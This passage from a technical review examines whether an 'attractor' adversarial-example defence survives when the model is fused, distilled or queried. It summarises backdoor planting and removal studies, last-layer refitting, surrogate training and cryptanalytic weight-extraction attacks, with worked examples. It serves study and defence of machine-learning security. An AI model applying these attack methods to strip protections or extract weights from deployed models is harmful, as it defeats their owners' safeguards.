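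All the attacks on the fused model altered its input images. The attacker used the weights to compute gradients through the complete network, but never tried to recover C. The results therefore show how much of the defence remains after fusing, but they are not evidence that fusing hides the parts.

### Fitting a new last layer

The following attack is an argument, which Zhang and colleagues did not test. The attacker keeps the shared layers and replaces the last one:

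1. Collect ordinary images of the kind the classifier is meant for. They need no labels.
2. Run the fused model on each image and write down the class with the highest score.
3. Remove the last layer and record the features h(x) for each image.
4. Fit a new last layer that predicts the recorded class from the features, with a penalty on large weights.

The threat model allows this, since it rules out access to the original training set but not to other images. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave the attacker a similar labelled dataset. The fit also takes little compute. *Post Training in Deep Learning with Last Kernel* (2016) points out that training only the last layer is a strongly convex problem under reasonable conditions, so it has a single best solution that standard methods find easily.

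The attacker should use the winning class rather than the exact scores. The old last layer reproduces the exact scores, so a fit to them could return C + W.

The attack's success depends on how the shared layers store the information. Suppose the fused score for "cat" is 3a + 2b, where a measures how much an image looks like a cat and b measures how well it matches the watermark tied to "cat". In ordinary photographs, b is unrelated to what the picture shows. So if a and b are separate features, a new last layer fitted to the labels will rely on a and give b a weight near zero.

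Mixing the features doesn't necessarily help the developer. If the shared layers provide a + b and a − b, the fused score is

$$2.5\,(a + b) + 0.5\,(a - b) = 3a + 2b$$

If the shared layers output the features a + b and a − b, a new last layer can weight each by 1.5 to get 3a and cancel b. But if the only feature is a + b, no last layer can remove b, so the attacker has to change the shared layers too.

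The extra output gives some reason to expect the easier case. C's last layer has to tell photographs from watermark patterns using only a weighted sum of the features, so training pushes the shared layers to separate the two kinds of input. But this applies to complete patterns, and faint traces of a pattern in a photograph might still mix with the features that identify a cat.

The attractors can mislead an attack only if small changes to a photograph alter the features that W reads, so these features must also vary among ordinary photographs. In a small sample, some of them will match the labels by chance, and the new layer will keep them. Using more images reduces these chance matches.

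Retraining a classifier's last layer can change which features it relies on. Classifiers often learn shortcuts, such as recognising a water bird by the water behind it. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), retraining the last layer was enough to get the best results on images where the shortcut fails, and retraining more layers could make the results worse. The method needs labelled images in which the shortcut and the class are balanced. An attacker on the fused model may get this balance without extra work, because randomly chosen watermarks have no systematic relation to what a photograph shows.

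### What backdoor removal shows

A backdoor makes a classifier give an answer the attacker chose whenever a trigger, such as a small patch, appears in the image. The attacker usually adds one by putting the trigger in some training images and giving them the chosen label. The network then learns two jobs with the same weights, much as the fused model does. The roles are reversed, because the defender is now the one who wants to remove the second job and keep the first.

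Min, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, tested whether retraining only a classifier's last layer could remove a backdoor. They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with four kinds of backdoor, then refitted the last layer on clean, correctly labelled images. When at least 10% of the training images carried the trigger, refitting reduced the backdoor's success rate to below 5% and lowered accuracy by at most 2.5 points. When 5% or fewer carried it, refitting usually failed.

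Plots of the features suggested why. When there were many triggered images, their features lay well away from those of the target class's clean images, but when there were few, the two sets were mixed together.

Changing the shared layers worked better in these harder cases. The table gives averages over the four backdoors, with the trigger in 1% or 0.5% of the training images:

| What the defender retrains | Clean accuracy | Backdoor success |
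|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.7% | 89.9% |
| Last layer only | 94.4% | 90.9% |
| All layers | 92.6% | 74.4% |
| All layers, starting with a random last layer | 93.6% | 52.6% |
| Shared layers only, under a fixed random last layer | 91.8% | 15.1% |

Retraining under a random last layer forces the shared layers to rearrange their features. Min and colleagues then developed a method that retrains the whole network while penalising any similarity between the new last layer and the old one. They report that it worked consistently, even with only 50 clean images.

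The fused attractor model is probably closer to the easy case, because watermark patterns appear regularly in its training and look nothing like photographs. A developer could try to tangle the features by showing the patterns less often. The last row of the table suggests that an attacker could still retrain the shared layers, at a loss of about three points of accuracy.

These defenders had correct labels, but the attacker doesn't need them. In *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data*, Pang, Sun and colleagues (2022) used only the suspect model's own answers in place of labels. They copied the model, reset some of the copy's weights to random values, and trained the copy to reproduce the original's scores on 2,500 clean images. They reset about 1% of the weights in the earliest layers, up to 27% in the deepest blocks, and 10% in the last layer. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the average success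 rate of six backdoors from 97.2% to 3.7%, while accuracy fell from 92.7% to 91.6%.

Copying only the winning class gave similar results, with 2.8% backdoor success and 90.5% accuracy. A backdoor stays inactive on clean images, so copying their scores doesn't copy it. In the fused model, however, W contributes to the score of every image, so an attacker who copies exact scores may also copy some of W. Copying only the winning class therefore matters more for the fused model.

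The images don't have to show objects the classifier was trained to recognize. When Pang and colleagues used pictures from Tiny-ImageNet, which has different classes, backdoor success still fell to 15.3% on average and accuracy was 91.1%. One backdoor, which blends faint noise into the image, still worked 61.8% of the time, perhaps because some of these pictures contain similar noise. A faint watermark might survive for the same reason.

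All of this makes separation likely, but removing a backdoor only requires that the trigger stop changing the label. An attacker on the fused model needs gradients that no longer strengthen the watermarks, and a network could ignore whole patterns while its gradients still point partly towards them. The attacker could test the refitted network by running PGD on it and submitting the altered images to the fused model with its detector on. If far more than 2.3% of them escaped on CIFAR-10, the refit would have removed at least part of W's influence.

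### Fine-tuning and pruning

An attacker could also fine-tune the complete fused model on ordinary images to try to remove the watermarks. In tests by Pang and colleagues, fine-tuning with correct labels reduced the average backdoor success rate to 21.3%. But it barely affected one of the six backdoors, which still succeeded 97.1% of the time.

Pruning removes units or weights that seem unimportant. Fine-pruning removes units in the last convolutional layer that stay inactive on clean images, then fine-tunes what is left. It did about as well as fine-tuning alone, at 22.6%, but would probably do less against attractors. In a ReLU network, a unit that is inactive on an image passes no gradient there, so it can't mislead an attack that starts from that image. The units that do mislead the attack are active on ordinary images, so fine-pruning would leave them in place.

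More selective methods first try to locate the hidden function. *Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples* (2024) describes a method that finds the units responsible for a backdoor, resets their weights to random values and retrains the network on a few clean images. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) instead estimates how a trigger shifts the features, then trains the network to classify images correctly despite the shift. In the paper's tests, this method worked better than pruning. An attacker on the fused model could estimate a similar shift by attacking some images with PGD and comparing their features before and after. The estimate would be imprecise, because the attack also shifts the features that C uses.

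Research on ownership watermarks suggests that fine-tuning and pruning often fail to remove them. In *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* (2025), a mark hidden in the weights stayed fully detectable after up to 100 epochs of fine-tuning. But when *Don't Forget to Sign the Gradients!* (2021) compared seven methods under pruning followed by fine-tuning, only the one it proposed survived consistently on all three benchmarks.

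But a surviving mark doesn't imply that W would survive. The owner of a mark only has to find a trace of it in the weights, and *RIGA* (2019) notes that retraining the output layers cannot erase a mark stored in earlier ones. Someone separating C from W can succeed even if traces of W remain in the early layers, as long as those traces no longer influence the gradients.

A more relevant case is *Piracy Resistant Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), which ties the mark to the model's normal accuracy. The mark survived 50 epochs of fine-tuning, and pruning could not destroy it without also ruining the classifier. A developer might try to protect W similarly by training C to depend on it. In the fused model, C doesn't depend on W, since it learns to classify photographs without using W's scores. *A Systematic Review on Model Watermarking for Neural Networks* (2020) warns that ordinary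 backdoor removal may erase a hidden task that is too loosely related to the main one, and recognising random patterns is almost unrelated to recognising animals and vehicles.

### Has anyone tried to separate a fused model?

Zhang and colleagues suspected that the obfuscation could be bypassed, although they knew of no effective attack. They also wrote that the method would not extend easily to models with more complex layouts, and that the intuition behind it still needed a rigorous formulation.

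No one appears to have published an attempt to separate such a model, though the refit would take little effort to test. The attractor paper appeared at the AsiaCCS security conference in 2022, and later papers from the same group went back to adding the parts openly. The 2021 paper on copies for different buyers relies on buyers seeing only the final label, and suggests protected hardware to hide the weights. Adding the parts openly suited its purpose because the seller could make a new copy without training, whereas training a classifier from scratch took about 3,800 seconds. *Adaptive Attractors* (Zhang, Fang and Chang, 2023) makes the same assumption about access and varies the weight of the attractors from image to image.

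Zhang and colleagues came closest to a separation experiment in their 2021 paper, when they tested colluding buyers. They assumed that the buyers had recovered all the weights of several copies, each with its own attractors, and averaged the copies' outputs. The attractors partly cancelled, and their influence fell steadily as more buyers joined. But each copy was a plain sum of its parts, and the colluders never tried to separate those parts.

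An attacker may also be able to avoid a trap without removing it. A related defence, called trapdoors, also trains traps into a single network. *Gotta Catch 'Em All* (2019) reports that an attacker who knew a trap's internal signature succeeded nearly 90% of the time on MNIST when the detector did not sample units at random.

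## Does distilling the assembled model into a new network remove the joins?

A developer can distil the assembled model M into a student network instead of training a fused model on both jobs from the start. A student that starts from random weights almost certainly contains no join between C and W. But it may fail to learn W, which would leave no defence to hide, or it may learn both functions in a form that an attacker can still separate. Zhang and colleagues did not test a distilled model, so the evidence comes from research on other uses of distillation.

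### What the student learns to match

Distillation usually compares probabilities, which the softmax function computes from the raw scores z:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/\tau}}$$

The number τ is called the temperature. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, write the student's loss as a weighted sum of two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{label} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{KD}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{KD} = -\tau^2 \sum_j p_j^{T} \log p_j^{S}$$

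The first term penalises answers that differ from the true labels. The second is smallest when the student's probabilities p^S equal the teacher's p^T. For the attractor defence, α should be zero or close to it, because training on the true labels teaches the student only C's task.

The temperature τ determines how much W affects the student's training loss. Suppose M's scores for cat, dog and truck are 8, 2 and 1, and W adds 0.5 to the truck score. At τ = 1, the probability of "truck" rises from 0.09% to 0.15%, which hardly affects the loss. At τ = 4, it rises from 12.4% to 13.9%. At very high temperatures, the loss behaves like the squared difference between the student's raw scores and the assembled model's, so every class counts equally.

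The developer can also train the student to match the teacher's hidden features. *BackWeak* (Wang and Zhao, 2025) calls this feature-based distillation and distinguishes it from response-based distillation, which uses only the outputs, and relation-based distillation, which preserves relationships between samples or features.

Defensive distillation, the older defence against adversarial examples, also relied on a high temperature, but its failure is not evidence about separation.

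### Why the joins disappear

In response-based distillation, the loss depends on the teacher only through its scores, so two teachers that compute the same function would train the student identically, even if one had C and W as separate branches and the other had no visible parts. The developer also chooses the student's layout, and can pick an ordinary network in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer. The student then has no addition to cut and no block of zeros to find, and the loss does not favor developing either.

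Research on unlearning, the removal of an ability from a trained model, supports this argument. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a 100-million-parameter language model on English and Korean, and a second model, the oracle, on English alone. They then trained two students to reproduce the oracle's outputs on text in both languages. One student started as a copy of the bilingual model and the other with random weights.

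The former bilingual model and the fresh student both matched the oracle closely. But when Lee and colleagues trained them on Korean for 500 steps, the former bilingual model relearned it quickly, while the fresh student learned it about as slowly as the oracle did. They found the same pattern in a 300-million-parameter model that had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. Two networks can therefore behave almost identically while one still has remnants of an earlier ability in its weights.

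A developer normally has no oracle, so Lee and colleagues also tried teachers whose unwanted ability they had suppressed with standard unlearning methods. One method cut accuracy on multiplication and division from 86.8% to 1.3%, and on addition and subtraction from 87.5% to 79.5%. Further training soon restored the suppressed model's lost ability. A randomly initialized student distilled from that model relearned it far more slowly, in some cases about as slowly as a model that had never seen the material. These comparisons are fairly demanding because they used the worst result from ten learning rates.

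Methods that edit a model in place still leave remnants of the knowledge they are meant to erase. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) reports that erased knowledge can return after fine-tuning on unrelated data, perhaps because the erasure barely changed the weights. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) compared methods for removing hazardous knowledge and found that all of them, including its own, became less effective after brief retraining.

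The analogy with an assembled classifier is limited because Lee and colleagues wanted one ability to disappear, whereas the attractor defence needs the student to learn both functions. They trained their student on Korean text paired with outputs in which the teacher's Korean was already suppressed. Their unlearning results suggest that C's original weights don't survive distillation, but the student in the attractor defence is still trained to reproduce C's function, and an attacker may be able to recover it from the student.

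Distillation also gives little protection if the device carries the detector, because an attacker can subtract W's scores from the student's to get C plus the student's copying errors. The better the student has learned W, the smaller those errors are.

### Why the starting weights matter

A student network can learn more from its teacher's outputs than they appear to contain if both networks started from the same weights. Alex Cloud and colleagues call this subliminal learning in their April 2026 *Nature* paper.

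Their simplest example uses the handwritten digits of MNIST. The teacher has ten outputs for the digits and a few auxiliary outputs that are not used in its training. The student starts from the teacher's initial weights and learns to reproduce only the auxiliary outputs, on inputs such as random noise. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) explains that the student is never trained on digits, labels or the teacher's digit scores. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that, with three auxiliary outputs, the student still classifies more than half of the MNIST test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

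A short calculation shows why the shared start matters. Let Δ be the change in the teacher's weights during training, and let the matrix J describe how the auxiliary outputs respond to small changes in the weights. Training has then shifted the teacher's auxiliary outputs by about JΔ. If the student minimises the squared difference, its first step changes its weights in the direction JᵀJΔ, and

$$\Delta \cdot J^{\top} J \Delta = \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

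The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's change, even though the loss does not involve digits. This holds only for small changes from the same starting point. Real training takes many steps, but *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) found that the alignment stayed weakly positive throughout and helped cause the transfer.

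Language models show a similar effect. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes a version in which researchers prompt a teacher to love owls, have it write sequences of numbers, filter out anything that refers to owls, and fine-tune a student on the rest. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that traits pass to the student despite such filtering, but not when teacher and student come from different base models. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) suggests that the student can decode the signal only if it shares the internal structures that produced the signal in the teacher.

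A developer who wants the student to carry no trace of the teacher's construction should therefore draw its starting weights independently. The risk is limited because C and W were trained separately, and no ordinary student shares starting weights with both. Stanton and colleagues also tested ordinary distillation on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes. Students agreed with their teachers on about 77% of test images whether or not they shared starting weights, although sharing them made their hidden features slightly more alike.

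### The first use of distillation for obfuscation

In *DeepObfuscation*, Xu, Su and colleagues (2018) describe their work as the first attempt to obfuscate deep learning models. They wanted to stop competitors from copying a well-designed architecture out of a product or fine-tuning its weights for a new task. Their method replaces the feature extractor (everything before the final classification layer) with a short chain of convolutional layers.

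Xu and colleagues make the replacement in two rounds. In the first, they train a small chain to imitate each block of the network, or each group of blocks, while freezing everything around it. They then fine-tune the result. In the second, they train one shallow chain to imitate this whole intermediate extractor. They choose filter sizes so that each feature depends on the same patch of the image as before. For instance, one 5×5 layer or two 3×3 layers can replace a ResNet block whose features depend on a 5×5 patch.

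The joint loss combines the teacher's hidden features with the true labels:

$$\arg\min_w \big\lVert \mathcal{T}(x) - \mathcal{S}_w(x) + \alpha\,(L_x - \mathcal{S}'_w(x)) \big\rVert$$

Here T(x) is the teacher's features, S_w(x) the student's features, L_x the true label, and S′_w(x) the prediction from passing the student's features through the teacher's remaining layers. The formula is shorthand, since features and labels are lists of different lengths. In practice, Xu and colleagues trained on the two targets in turn.

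They tested the method on three networks trained on CIFAR-10, and the final students had only five or seven convolutional layers. To measure how useful a stolen model would be, they also fine-tuned the originals and the students on CIFAR-100 and on STL10, a small ten-class dataset.

| Network | Accuracy | Size (MB) | Time (µs) | Fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 | Fine-tuned on STL10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
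| GoogLeNet | 90.83% | 2.51 | 17.85 | 66.50% | 79.15% |
| Its student | 90.92% | 2.49 | 7.01 | 63.59% | 77.95% |
| ResNet-18 | 90.94% | 43.36 | 10.50 | 66.92% | 78.86% |
| Its student | 91.04% | 11.38 | 5.17 | 64.77% | 75.97% |
| DenseNet-121 | 90.14% | 4.24 | 35.53 | 67.16% | 78.45% |
| Its student | 90.31% | 4.21 | 5.52 | 62.91% | 76.90% |

The students lost no accuracy and ran two to six times faster, which is unusual for an obfuscation method. They were less effective at deterring fine-tuning. The ResNet student reached 76% on STL10, about three points below the original, while a network trained from scratch on the same data reached 59%, so a thief would still gain a great deal by starting from the obfuscated model.

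DeepObfuscation hides a network's architecture. Xu and colleagues argue convincingly that nobody can recover the original layout from the student, because the student does not contain it. They did not try to hide or separate parts with different functions.

Applying their recipe to an assembled model could even preserve the join. Suppose the developer has merged C and W into one chain, so that some of the last hidden features belong to C and the rest to W. Training the student to match each feature would recreate this division, and the reused final layer would still hold C's weights in one set of columns and W's in another. An attacker who worked out which features predict the class could delete the others. To hide the join, the developer should train the student to match only the combined scores.

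### The coverage problem

A student learns only what its training inputs bring out. Suppose M's score for "cat" is 4c + 3w, where c is 1 for pictures of cats and 0 otherwise, and w is 1 when an image contains a certain faint pattern. A student that learns 4c and ignores w is wrong by 3 whenever the pattern appears:

| Share of training inputs with the pattern | Mean squared error from ignoring w |
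|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.009 |
| Half | 4.5 |

If the pattern never appears in the training images, the loss is the same for this student as for one that learned the whole function. If it appears in 1 in 1,000 images, the error from ignoring it is still small. Being off by 0.3 on every image would add ten times as much error, so training would mostly reduce other errors. If the pattern appears in half the images, the student has to learn w. But since c and w vary independently, it could easily devote one unit to each, and an attacker could then delete the second unit and keep 4c.

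Unlike this example, the watermark decoder W adds a small but steep contribution to every image's score, which causes a different problem. Suppose C rises steadily from 0 to 1 as a single pixel goes from black to white, a slope of about 0.004 per brightness level. Suppose also that W is a ripple 0.03 high that rises and falls once every six levels, with a slope of 0.01 per level in each direction.

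A student that learned C and replaced the ripple with its average would never differ from M by more than 0.015. Its slope would be 0.004 everywhere, while M's slope alternates between 0.014 and −0.006, so at half of all brightness levels the student's gradient would point the opposite way from M's. The distillation loss would be almost zero even though the attractors would be gone.

The developer can counter this by choosing the training inputs. The teacher can score any image, so the training set could include watermarked images, images partway to an attractor, and images from attacks on M. The developer could also penalize differences between the student's gradients and M's, though this makes training take more compute. Such inputs can strongly affect what a student learns. In *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, Ma (2025) used a clean teacher to give a student a backdoor, by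 adding triggered and altered images that the teacher already misclassified to the training set.

### How closely students match their teachers

Even with good inputs, the student may not copy the teacher accurately. Stanton and colleagues measured fidelity, the share of test images on which student and teacher choose the same class. On MNIST, a small network matched a teacher with the same architecture on more than 99% of images, given enough training data. On CIFAR-100, agreement between two 56-layer residual networks stayed below 80%, even after they added 50,000 synthetic images to the training set.

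They also distilled ensembles, which average the outputs of several separately trained networks. An ensemble is an assembled model, though all of its parts do the same job. With five parts, the best of many training recipes produced a student that reached 86% agreement with the ensemble. Students trained by an unrelated teacher often agreed with the ensemble nearly as well, so much of the agreement must have come from the student and the ensemble both being right, rather than from the student learning anything particular to its teacher. Such a student would miss a peculiarity like W.

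Students fell short mainly because training didn't find weights that matched the teacher, not because they lacked capacity. Even students with the teacher's own architecture fell short. A 20-layer student agreed with its teacher on only 79% of its training images after 300 epochs and 83% after 5,000. Extra data improved agreement on new images but made the training images harder to match. Under the heaviest image distortions, agreement on training images fell to about 60%. A developer who adds many watermarked and attacked images may run into the same problem.

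Later work has qualified the earlier findings but not overturned them. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that fidelity always fell short of 100%, but that students with higher fidelity gained more from distillation. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that distillation raised fidelity in language models, but that fidelity was only weakly related to the student's performance.

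Agreement on labels also doesn't show whether the student has kept the attractor defence. W rarely changes the label, so C alone should agree with M on almost every clean image, and a student could score very well without having learned W. A developer would need to check whether the student's gradients still lead to attractors and whether the detector still catches attacks made on the student.

Stanton and colleagues did get nearly 100% agreement by starting the student from a mixture of random weights and the teacher's final weights. With 25% or less of the teacher in the mixture, training ended in a poor solution, but with 37.5% it reached the teacher's solution. Doing this with an assembled model could bring the joins back, because training might move the student towards the teacher's weights, including the zeros.

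Lee and colleagues used a similar mixture in their unlearning work to save computation:

$$\theta_{start} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{teacher} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here N is random noise at the scale of ordinary starting weights. More noise made the unwanted ability harder to relearn, but the damage to the model took more training to repair. At its strongest, the method was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and needed 60% to 80% as much computation. Repair was harder on Gemma-2-2B, a public language model with about two billion parameters. Its accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 55% to 49% with α = 0.25, and to 25%, the score expected from guessing, with α = 0.6. Lee and colleagues attribute this to limited training, since they had only 0.015% as much data as was used to train the original model.

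How well the noise hides a join depends on its size, β, as well as its share, α. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a teacher weight of typical size 1 shrinks to 0.4, while a zero between C and W becomes about 0.06, so the two blocks would still stand out at the start of training. With β = 1, the former zeros would be about 0.6, and the blocks would be much harder to see.

### Which hidden behaviours pass through distillation

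Backdoors give a more direct test of whether a student learns a second function. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, planted backdoors in ResNet-50 classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They distilled each into a smaller ResNet-18 using only clean images. The table gives the share of triggered images that each network assigned to the attacker's chosen class:

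| Trigger | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Small patch (BadNets) | 99.1% | 0.1% |
| Pattern blended into the image (Blend) | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Artificial reflection (Refool) | 97.7% | 0.8% |
| Slight warping (WaNet) | 100.0% | 0.1% |
| Natural local pattern (Spatial DAR) | 100.0% | 96.2% |
| Natural low-frequency pattern (Frequency DAR) | 100.0% | 96.7% |

The first four behaviours disappeared, as expected from the coverage argument, because the clean images did not contain the triggers. The last two come from the paper's own method, DAR, which searches the clean images for a pattern that many of them already share, such as a particular look in the bottom right corner, and changes the labels of those images before the teacher is trained. The attacker can later paste the pattern into any picture. Because the pattern already occurs in clean images, distilling on them still exposes the student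 to the hidden rule. In a smaller test, the success rate fell from at least 95% to zero when the distillation data left out the attacker's chosen class.

*BackWeak* shows that a behaviour can also pass to a student that never sees its trigger. Wang and Zhao trained a normal classifier, then fine-tuned it on a faint trigger at about a hundredth of the usual learning rate, with the final layer frozen. They suggest that this ties the backdoor to the main task, so that it slightly changes the teacher's outputs on clean images too. Students with different architectures learned from clean images that the attacker had never used. With response-based distillation, the trigger worked on 93% to 99% of images on CIFAR-10 and 70% to 81% on a 50-class subset of ImageNet. It worked on fewer than 6% in networks without the backdoor, so it was not simply a strong adversarial pattern.

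The attractor defence resembles these surviving backdoors in that W adds to M's score on every clean image, so distillation is less certain to remove W completely than the ordinary triggers would suggest. But a student could keep some trace of W and still lose the defence, because attractors depend on the exact direction of the gradient around every image, while a backdoor needs only a rough copy of one strong response to one pattern. W is also a separate network that the developer adds at the end, without the gentle joint training that *BackWeak* relies on.

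### Whether the student keeps the two functions apart

Even if the student learns both functions, it may store them in different places. Lee and colleagues looked for this separation in their backdoor study. They found the four or eight channels (groups of units that apply the same filter) that contributed most to the attacker's class on triggered images. They then ranked those channels against ordinary ones by how much each contributed on 20,000 clean images.

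For the four ordinary triggers, these channels ranked between the 1st and 22nd percentiles, so clean images hardly used them. For DAR, they ranked between the 28th and 79th, in teachers and students alike. The backdoors that survived distillation were therefore the ones that shared channels with the main task. This is encouraging for a developer because a student that has learned W from clean images may also have mixed it with C.

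Functions that share channels may still be separable, though. One defence prunes channels whose output can change sharply after small changes in the input. It removed Spatial DAR completely from both networks tested, with no loss of accuracy, but left Frequency DAR working on at least 97% of images. W resembles Spatial DAR more closely, because its scores are small and its gradients are large. An attacker could therefore try pruning the student's most sensitive channels.

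A distilled student is also vulnerable to the attacks that work on fused models, such as refitting the last layer on ordinary images. The attacker could also distil the student again on clean images, using only the student's top label for each image. The coverage problem would then help the attacker, who wants to keep C and remove W.

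## What can an adversary take without finding the parts?

Anyone who holds an obfuscated model can still run it on any input and read the output. An attacker who runs it on their own device faces no query fees or limits, and no operator is watching for suspicious queries. They can use the outputs to train an imitation or, for small ReLU networks, to work out the weights. They can also prepare adversarial examples on a different classifier and use the protected one only to test them.

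### Training a surrogate

To train a surrogate, the attacker runs the model on many ordinary images, records the top label for each, and trains a new network to give the same labels. This is distillation by an outsider, and the result is rarely an exact copy. *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier argument that learning from examples is a fundamentally limited way to get a functionally equivalent model.

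That limit doesn't protect the attractor defence. Training on top labels tends to leave out the watermark decoder W, and the attacker is better off with a copy that lacks it. The attacker can run PGD on the copy and submit the altered images to M. This method uses only labels, so it works the same way whether the developer has joined, obfuscated, fused or distilled the parts.

### Reading weights from the bends in a function

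Exact recovery relies on a ReLU network's output being piecewise linear. The output is a linear function of the input as long as no unit switches on or off. Where a unit switches, the slope changes by an amount that depends on that unit's weights.

Take a network with two inputs and two hidden units:

$$f(x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(3x_1 + x_2 - 6) + 5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + 2x_2)$$

The attacker can query f but doesn't know the numbers. They pick two inputs and compare the output at the midpoint with the average of the outputs at the ends. If the two differ, there is a bend somewhere in between, and repeated halving locates it. Suppose this leads to the point (1, 3), where the first unit switches. The attacker then measures the slopes on both sides:

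| | Slope in x₁ | Slope in x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| First unit off | 5 | 10 |
| First unit on | 11 | 12 |
| Difference | 6 | 2 |

The second unit is on throughout, so it cancels in the difference. The ratio 6 to 2 gives the first unit's weights as (3, 1), up to a scaling factor. At that scale, the bias is −6, because the bend is at (1, 3) and 3 × 1 + 1 × 3 − 6 = 0.

The sign is harder to find, because a unit with weights (−3, −1) that is active on the other side of the bend would produce the same difference. The second unit determines the sign here. Its bend changes the slopes by (5, 10), which is the whole slope on one side of the first unit's bend, so the first unit must be inactive on that side. In a wide layer, the attacker needs a set of signs that matches the slopes everywhere, and each extra unit doubles the number of combinations.

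Once the attacker knows the first layer, they can compute what the second layer receives for any input and repeat the procedure there. They can recognise a unit in a deeper layer because the surface on which it switches bends wherever it crosses the surface of an earlier unit.

### How far exact recovery has come

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) turned this idea into a practical attack by treating the network like a cipher with the weights as its key. According to Liu and colleagues, the attack recovered a digit classifier with 100,000 parameters in less than an hour, using about three million queries. But it tried every combination of signs, which limited it to small networks with at most about three layers.

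In 2024, other researchers recovered the signs of the weights in a network with eight layers of 256 units in polynomial time, meaning the work grows only as a power of the network's size. But they assumed the attacker already knew the rest of the weights, which nobody could yet recover beyond the third layer.

Liu and colleagues traced this obstacle to two problems. In deep layers, the equations for a unit's weights often have too few independent rows, and bends from later layers can be mistaken for bends in the layer under attack. After correcting both problems, they recovered networks with eight layers of eight units from queries alone. Their CIFAR-10 network took about 20 hours on a desktop processor. They recovered 99.9% of the weights that could affect its output, but the missing weights affected the output for about a quarter of inputs. The share of recovered weights overstates the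 attack's success because the first layer, which is the easiest to recover, holds about 98% of this network's weights. With 16 units per layer, the attack stalled at the seventh layer.

These attacks need the scores. An attacker who sees only labels can use the boundary between two predicted classes, which is flat except where a unit switches on or off and bends it. Each bend gives a little information about that unit, and many bends together give its weights up to scale and sign. A polynomial-time method for this appeared in 2025, but Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, found an exception for units that are almost always on. Such a unit rarely causes a bend, and finding an input that switches it off becomes exponentially harder with depth. They instead recover the unit from its effect on the bends of the next layer.

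The same researchers, Ito, Miura and Todo, ran the first complete label-only attack on trained deep networks in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (September 2026). They compare a unit's weights with the direction of the class boundary on either side of a bend. The angle between them varies more from bend to bend on the side where the unit is on, so they can find the sign without further queries. They recovered digit and clothing classifiers with four or six hidden layers of 16 units, missing only units that were on for at most 1% of inputs. The copies agreed with the originals on 98.5% to 100% of test inputs, but these inputs were random noise, not pictures. *Normal Alignment* (2026) offers another polynomial-time way to find all the signs from labels.

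The table shows how long the queries alone would take at the speed of the obfuscated LeNet that Zhou and colleagues timed, 1.6 seconds per 1,000 runs:

| Attack | Answers used | Network | Queries | Query time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov | Scores | 100,000 parameters | 3 million | 1.3 hours |
| Liu and colleagues | Scores | 8 layers of 8 units | 930 million | 17 days |
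| Ito and colleagues | Labels | 4 layers of 16 units | 5.3 billion | 98 days |
| Ito and colleagues | Labels | 6 layers of 16 units | 106 billion | 5.4 years |

An attacker who can copy the obfuscated program to many machines can divide these times by the number of machines. Protected hardware that ties the model to one device prevents this.

*Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can also extract convolutional networks without knowing the architecture in advance. A convolutional unit depends on only a small patch of the image, so its recovered weights are zero everywhere else. The size of the patch gives the filter size, and the distance between neighbouring patches gives how far the filter moves at each step. The attack recovered the architecture of every network tested, both from scores and from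 labels. False layer sizes in a model file would therefore not mislead this kind of attacker.

For deeper networks, Jayaram, Woodruff and Zhang (2020) proved a weaker result in *Span Recovery for Deep Neural Networks with Applications to Input Obfuscation*. They considered a first layer that combines n inputs into k independent sums. Under mild assumptions, about kn log k queries reveal at least k/2 of the directions in input space to which that layer responds, however many layers follow. These directions are not the weights, but they show which changes to the input do not affect the output. In experiments on digit classifiers, they usually found all the directions to which the layer responds, then added heavy noise along directions that do not affect the output. The resulting images looked like noise to a person, but the network still confidently labelled them as digits.

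Exact recovery is still far from working on the classifiers that developers normally ship. Most of these attacks assume fully connected layers, unrestricted inputs and high-precision arithmetic, often 64-bit, while phones usually compute with 32 bits or fewer. The attacked networks are also plain chains of layers, whereas the CIFAR-10 classifier in the attractor experiments has 20 layers and skip connections.

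### What recovery means for a hidden join

Where an attacker can feasibly recover a ReLU network exactly from queries, no rewriting that preserves the network's function can hide separate parts in it. The attack doesn't use the code, so disguising the code doesn't help. Cryptographers have proved a general theorem that establishes the same limit for functions that queries can reveal completely.

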